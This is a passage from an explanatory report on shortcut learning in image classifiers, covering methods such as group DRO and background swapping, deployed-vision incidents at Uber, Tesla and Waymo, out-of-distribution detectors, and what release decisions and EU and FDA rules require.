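A method that trains without group labels may still use them to choose its settings. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all methods in this field do so. Gourabathina and colleagues measured how much this matters for Just Train Twice, a method that trains a second network with extra weight on the first one's mistakes. Its published worst-group accuracy was 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on the celebrity photographs, with settings chosen using group labels. When the settings were chosen without group labels, it reached 71.2% and 48.3%. The latter is below the 57.6% that ordinary training scored on the celebrity photographs.

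Group DRO can also select the wrong classifier when group labels are incomplete. Suppose one classifier has a loss of 0.3 in every group, and another has a loss of 0.25 in the labelled groups and 0.9 in a group that nobody labelled. Group DRO selects the second because its loss on the labelled groups is lower. Gourabathina and colleagues proved that for at least one choice of omitted group, either ordinary training already does as well as possible on the labelled groups, or group DRO could select a solution that does worse than ordinary training on the omitted group.

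### Lost accuracy, remaining cues and useful context

Group DRO and last-layer retraining each lower average accuracy on Waterbirds by three to four points when the average is weighted as if the old correlation between bird and background still held. Some loss is expected, as in the two-feature model from the theory section, because the background helps predict the label while the correlation lasts. A developer who expects the correlation to remain stable could reasonably choose not to use either method.

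Average accuracy dropped more on the chest X-rays that Gourabathina and colleagues used. Their method lowered it from 88.6% to 79.6% while raising worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.3%. Retraining the last layer with equal numbers of each diagnosis label, without considering patient groups, gave almost the same result, with 79.3% average accuracy and 74.6% worst-group accuracy. The original gap between average and worst-group accuracy may therefore have had more to do with a rare label than with a spurious correlate.

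Suppressing one cue can leave others in place. Müller and Berens controlled for a single known cue and warn that a network may switch to another. Background swapping has the same weakness because it doesn't remove a misleading mark on the object itself.

Removing a model's reliance on context can also cause new errors. In the unlearning study, a LLaVA model corrected 464 of its earlier errors on 2,400 questions and made 18 new ones. The study's new errors were mostly about small, distant or partly hidden objects, where a person might also use the surroundings. They were rare, but such cases would be more common for a system used on distant wildlife.

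### Results on other datasets

Roder and Schweighofer tested the older methods on Spawrious, the collection of generated dog pictures. The table shows worst-group accuracy on three of its six versions and on a similar collection of generated vehicle pictures that they made.

| Test | Ordinary | Group DRO | New last layer | Background swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, one-to-one, easy | 89.1% | 91.9% | 89.6% | 88.9% |
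| Dogs, one-to-one, medium | 34.5% | 54.9% | 45.2% | 72.5% |
| Dogs, many-to-many, hard | 51.3% | 47.1% | 39.1% | 64.3% |
| Vehicles | 9.5% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 87.2% |

Group DRO helped on all the one-to-one versions, where every breed also appears against a shared background. It did slightly worse than ordinary training on all the many-to-many versions, which have no such background. Last-layer retraining did worse than ordinary training on four of the six versions. The success of both methods on Waterbirds therefore depends on the data containing the right exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background.

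Background swapping improved worst-group accuracy on five of the six versions. The exception was the version the researchers had used to choose its settings. The method also worked for a vision transformer on Waterbirds, raising worst-group accuracy from 63.1% to 90.8% without a new search for settings. This is good evidence that it works for other objects and networks when the background is the cue. But all these pictures are composites or were made by image generators, so the results don't establish how well the method would work on real photographs from a new place.

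The last-layer method also has some support outside Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on ImageNet-9 objects with random backgrounds. Accuracy improved on new pictures of that kind and on objects pasted onto paintings, with only a small loss on the original photographs. It improved only slightly on drawings and other renditions of the same objects, where the background was not the main difficulty.

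Unlearning also helped on question sets made by other researchers. On one that tests for misleading cues, the LLaVA model's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 78.3%, according to the table that counts new and corrected errors. Another table in the same study gives 71.9% after unlearning.

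## Deployed systems: incidents, risks and release decisions

Errors in deployed vision systems come to light through crashes, complaints and the company's own logs. These records can show that a system gave a wrong answer, but seldom why. To prove that a spurious correlate was responsible, someone has to rerun the system on the same scene with the cue changed, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they edited out the copyright tag. Crash investigators usually can't do this, because they have a recording of one event but the company keeps the software. Official files on several road incidents describe in detail what a system detected or missed, but none proves that it relied on a spurious correlate.

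### A pedestrian who was never labelled as one

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, which used cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the system recorded in the seconds before the crash.

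| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
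| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system used an object's label and earlier positions to predict its path, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. After every change but the last, it treated the woman as stationary until it had a new series of positions. It then predicted that a "vehicle" or "bicycle" in the next lane would stay in that lane. The sensors detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the system did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

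According to the NTSB, the system never labelled her a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and its design made no allowance for jaywalkers. The NTSB describes a gap in the design rather than a correlation learned from training data, although the failure resembles that of a classifier that needs the usual background to recognise an object. The bicycle may also have contributed to the changing labels, but this is a guess. Testing either idea would have meant running the software on the same woman at a crosswalk, or without the bicycle. Nearly all the labels came from lidar, so the crash is also not purely an example of image classification.

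The wrong labels were one of several causes. The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second, which Uber had designed it to do to prevent violent reactions to false alarms. By then the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The safety operator was streaming a television show and looked up about a second before the crash. Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the automated system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The factory braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

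Uber's test cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times. A large number of trips is weak evidence of how a system handles rare situations unless someone examines those situations separately.

After the crash, Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). This is weak evidence that the software would handle other unusual pedestrians, because Uber revised it in response to this crash. The revised software also kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, which probably matters more because it helps the system predict the object's path even when the label is wrong.

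### Driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Tesla sells a driver assistance system called Full Self-Driving, which relies on cameras alone and requires a driver to supervise it. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian.

By March 2026 the investigation covered nine crashes. In those NHTSA had reviewed, the system did not detect that the conditions were impairing its cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026). Tesla's answers to the regulator revealed other crashes in similar conditions, in which the software had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update might have made a difference in three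 of the nine crashes. The regulator moved the investigation to a more advanced stage, covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

The file establishes the conditions and the late or missing warnings, but it gives no evidence of a spurious correlate. The simpler explanation is that glare and fog hid the road. In that case the system lacked information, unlike a classifier that follows the snow rule, which has plenty but uses the wrong part. The nine crashes don't give a failure rate either, because the file doesn't relate them to the miles that Tesla's customers drove in such conditions. The regulator also believes that problems with Tesla's data and labelling may have led to an undercount of crashes.

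The investigation was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). NHTSA asked for the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise. Average performance over all driving would answer neither request, because most driving takes place in good visibility.

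### Robotaxis in closed lanes

In spring 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly entered freeway construction zones. Waymo's July 2026 recall notice, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), covers 3,871 vehicles. It describes six events in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19, in which the cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

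According to the notice, the cars in Phoenix failed to recognise the signs, while those in the Bay Area may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Of the two Bay Area explanations, only the first is a visual error. The part of the form for describing the cause is blank, so it is unclear from the notice whether the software relied on a cue that was missing, such as a parked construction vehicle.

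Waymo began installing new software on June 16 and started to resume freeway driving on June 25. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents. California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways starting November 11 because of their "recurring incursions" into construction zones, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo also stopped freeway trips in its other markets, and later in November it recalled 4,488 vehicles. The new incidents show that the June update did not solve the problem, but not that the same fault returned, because the later closures may have looked different.

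Other Waymo recalls involve no obvious failure of recognition. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a fault in which a car could slow down without stopping after it detected a lane that might be too flooded to cross. In another recall, cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus drove on while its red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars were already responding to the bus, so the fault seems to lie in what they did next.

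The school bus fix is also in doubt. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the regulator opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the new software, according to *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* in The Machine Record, an online registry.

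### A bald head and a football

A much less serious failure became famous in October 2020, when an automatic camera at a Scottish football match between Inverness Caledonian Thistle and Ayr United kept turning away from the play to follow a bald linesman. People concluded that the software had mistaken his head for the ball.

The footage shows where the camera pointed. That the system confused the linesman's bald head with the ball is an inference, though a convincing one. If it is right, the error came from resemblance and not from a spurious correlation, since bald heads don't usually accompany footballs as snow accompanies wolves. The error still had the features that make shortcuts troublesome: it was easy to explain afterwards, and it kept happening because the linesman stayed on the pitch.

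### Why a few errors can matter so much

A developer may see few errors from a cue before conditions change. In the CounterAnimal photographs described earlier, one CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. If $\pi$ is the share of photographs taken on grass, the group formula gives

$$A = 0.976\,(1-\pi) + 0.709\,\pi = 0.976 - 0.267\,\pi .$$

| Share of bears on grass | Accuracy | Errors per 1,000 photographs | Errors on grass |
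|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 37 | 15 |
| 50% | 84% | 158 | 146 |
| 100% | 71% | 291 | 291 |

If 5% of the bears were on grass, the developer would see 15 such errors in 1,000 photographs. A research station that photographs bears only in summer could see nearly 300 per 1,000. The gap between these two accuracies is larger than is typical, because the researchers picked the backgrounds on which this model did best and worst.

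The errors also come in clusters. If a system makes random errors on 5% of its images, the chance of ten errors in a row is $0.05^{10}$, or about one in ten trillion, but ten in a row are normal at a site where the condition causing the errors lasts all day. A second copy of the same classifier is no protection, and neither is a majority vote over successive images, because the same condition affects every copy and every image. Waymo's July notice gives dates for 13 events, and 12 of them happened on two days. Its cars run similar software, so if one car fails to recognise a closure, the next may fail too.

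A shortcut can make a classifier very confident in a wrong answer. In the two-feature model from the theory section, the best rule gives a photograph the score $2x_o + 8x_b$, where $x_o$ is the object feature and $x_b$ the background feature. The score is also the logarithm of the odds in favour of the label $+1$. Take a typical photograph with that label but a reversed background, so that $x_o = 1$ and $x_b = -1$. The score is $2 - 8 = -6$, and the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label is

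$$\frac{1}{1+e^{6}} \approx 0.0025 .$$

It is therefore 99.75% confident in the wrong label. A hospital that sends only low-confidence images to a doctor would not send this one.

Finally, the errors may all affect the same people. The network that relied on chest drains did worst on patients with untreated collapsed lungs. When a robotaxi enters a closed lane, the people at greatest risk include construction workers, who did not choose to ride in it. Averages over all patients or all trips obscure such harm because the affected group is much smaller than the total.

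### Detectors of unfamiliar images

One possible safeguard is an out-of-distribution detector, which recognises images unlike the training data and passes them to a person. It gives each image a familiarity score, and the developer usually sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ordinary images. Its usefulness then depends on how many unfamiliar images it wrongly accepts.

In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained a small convolutional network on versions of Waterbirds in which 50%, 70% or 90% of the birds had their usual background. At 50%, the background gives no information about the bird. They then tested the detector on landscapes of land and water, as well as on unrelated images. Neither label fit any of these images, so the detector should have rejected them all. The table shows the share it wrongly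 accepted.

| Unfamiliar images | 50% on usual background | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landscapes of land and water | 59.9% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| Scenes from the iSUN collection | 19.7% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| Scenes from the LSUN collection | 22.6% | 43.3% | 52.7% |
| Images of numbers | 15.3% | 25.5% | 43.9% |

The detector did worse as the correlation became stronger, most clearly on the unrelated images. For landscapes, the standard deviation across the four training runs was about 12 percentage points, so the rise from 60% to 74% could partly be chance. The detector also accepted most landscapes when the background gave no information about the bird. Much of the difficulty must therefore come from landscapes looking like training pictures with the bird missing.

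The network's predictions show the influence of the background more directly. On average, it labelled 93.9% of the water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the land scenes "landbird". Ming and colleagues found the same behaviour in a grey-hair classifier trained on celebrity photographs. Men made up 82.9% of the grey-haired people in those photographs, and the classifier labelled 86.5% of bald men "grey hair".

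Some detectors use the network's internal features instead of its final output. One measures how far an image's features are from the average for each label, allowing for how much they normally vary. With 70% of the birds on their usual background, it wrongly accepted only 0.8% of the unrelated images, compared with 47.5% for a detector that used the network's confidence. But it wrongly accepted 69.4% of the landscapes, compared with 74.7% for the confidence-based detector. A developer who tested it only on unrelated images, as was common practice, would have thought it nearly perfect.

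Ming and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified model, some images that contain the cue but not the object still receive arbitrarily high confidence. The proof does not establish how common such images are. Their experiments used a small network, and a detector built on a newer model may do better. Developers should still test any detector on images that contain a known cue without the object, such as hummingbird feeders without birds.

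### What a release decision needs

Before releasing a system, a developer should be able to name the cues it might use and report a test of each. Explanation tools can suggest some of these cues, and so can the people who make the images. A radiographer knows which patients have a portable scan, for example, and a biologist knows which cameras stand in snow. The test can add or remove the cue by editing images, or it can use unedited images in which the cue does not predict the label. Recording the cues that turned out not to matter also helps the next team avoid repeating the work.

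The results for each group should include the sample size. If a classifier is right on 20 of 25 images of wolves on grass, its accuracy for that group is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 91%. With 320 right out of 400, the interval is about 76% to 84%. Even if a system makes no errors on $n$ independent images, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate is roughly $3/n$, which is 3% for 100 images and 1% for 300. Images from the same camera or patient resemble each other, so 300 images from three cameras give much less certainty than 300 independent images.

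The external test data should come from a site where the link between cue and label differs. Developers should also report results for each site separately, since pooling data across hospitals inflated the AUROC in the pneumonia study.

Many published studies lack this kind of evidence. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies that adapted large pretrained models to medical images. They could confirm an independent external test in 173 of them (24.5%). Only ten studies (1.4%) reported evidence about calibration or uncertainty. Calibration means that a system's confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. A company applying to sell a product may have carried out tests beyond those in the research studies, but the figures suggest that a hospital can't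 assume a published model has been tested on external data or checked for calibration.

The hospital also has to set each threshold using its own labelled images, as the missed cases of fluid in the lungs at Stanford showed. The sample must include enough patients with each disease. A thousand X-rays with only five cases of a rare disease are hardly enough to set a threshold for it.

After release, a developer often learns the correct answers late or not at all, so accuracy is harder to monitor than each group's share of the inputs. In the polar bear example, the developer can see that half the photographs now show grass without knowing which bears the model missed. The formula then predicts an accuracy of about 84%, provided that the accuracy within each group hasn't changed. Monitoring also needs consistent records of failures, which the regulator found lacking at Tesla.

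Someone must then be able to act on a warning. Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving after the clusters of events in April and May, and the company withdrew from freeways altogether in November. Both fallbacks were workable because the cars could still use other roads. In Tempe, the fallback was a human supervisor, who had at most 1.2 seconds after the system recognised the emergency and received an alert only in the last 0.2 seconds. She had been looking down at the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. A developer can therefore rely on a human supervisor as a safeguard only after testing that people in that job stay attentive and have time to respond.

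A repaired system needs the same evidence as a new one, because retraining can greatly reduce reliance on a known cue but may leave the system reliant on others. A convincing test of Waymo's June update would have included closures with different signs, cones and lighting from those in Phoenix and the Bay Area.

### What European and American rules require

The EU AI Act places its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices that use AI. Article 10 requires training and test data to be sufficiently representative and to take account of the setting where the system will be used. Under Article 13, the developer must tell users about foreseeable circumstances that could reduce accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and mentions backup plans as one way to achieve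 robustness. Article 72 requires monitoring after the system goes on sale.

These articles cover much of the evidence a developer would need to find a shortcut, but they don't mention spurious correlations or set a minimum accuracy for the worst group. A developer could report a representative average and still miss an important group that nobody had labelled. Cars come mainly under separate vehicle laws.

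The EU AI Act's rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 for many high-risk systems, and from August 2027 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical imaging systems before companies can sell them. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends testing on data independent of the training data, reporting results for relevant subgroups and planning how to monitor performance. Separate guidance from December 2024 explains how a company can get approval in advance for specified updates if it describes how it will test them. FDA guidance is not binding, but a company that departs from it still has to satisfy the agency's reviewers.

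### When relying on a cue may be acceptable

Removing every shortcut may not be possible or worth the effort. A cue can be good enough if its link to the label is stable, the use is narrow, errors do little harm and someone monitors it for changes. In the two-feature model, the rule that relies mostly on the background makes fewer errors than the object-only rule as long as fewer than about 16% of the photographs have a reversed background. A biologist sorting pictures from one fixed camera could use such a rule, check a sample every month and stop using it if the share of reversed backgrounds approached 16%.

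A stable cue must also work for the cases in which people need the system's help. A network that relies on chest drains might keep its high score for years and still be of little use, because patients with drains have already been diagnosed.

The other argument for tolerating some strange errors is that human drivers make errors too. Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers reports. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that, after the school bus incidents, the company's chief safety officer said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. These are the company's own figures, but if they are roughly right, taking the cars off the road because they sometimes misread a construction zone could lead to more injuries.

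But an average can be excellent while one group does badly, for crash rates as well as for accuracy. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers have one serious crash per million miles on every kind of road. A robotaxi has 0.04 on ordinary roads and 10 in construction zones, which make up 0.1% of its miles. Its overall rate is

$$0.999 \times 0.04 + 0.001 \times 10 \approx 0.05 ,$$

which is 95% lower than the human rate, even though the robotaxi is ten times as dangerous as a human driver in a construction zone. Waymo's actual crash rate there may be low, since it reported no collisions in the autumn incidents. The overall figure can't settle the matter either way.

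In this example, keeping the robotaxi out of construction zones would remove a fifth of its serious crashes and preserve nearly all of its advantage. Banning it from freeways would give up more of that advantage, because some passengers would make the same trips in cars with human drivers. Which restriction is better depends on how reliably the company can identify construction zones in advance.

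The alternative to a deployed system may also be another machine. In the Tempe crash, it was the Volvo's factory braking system, a simpler system that does not drive the car. Uber had switched it off. In Volvo's simulation, it would have prevented the crash in most variations.
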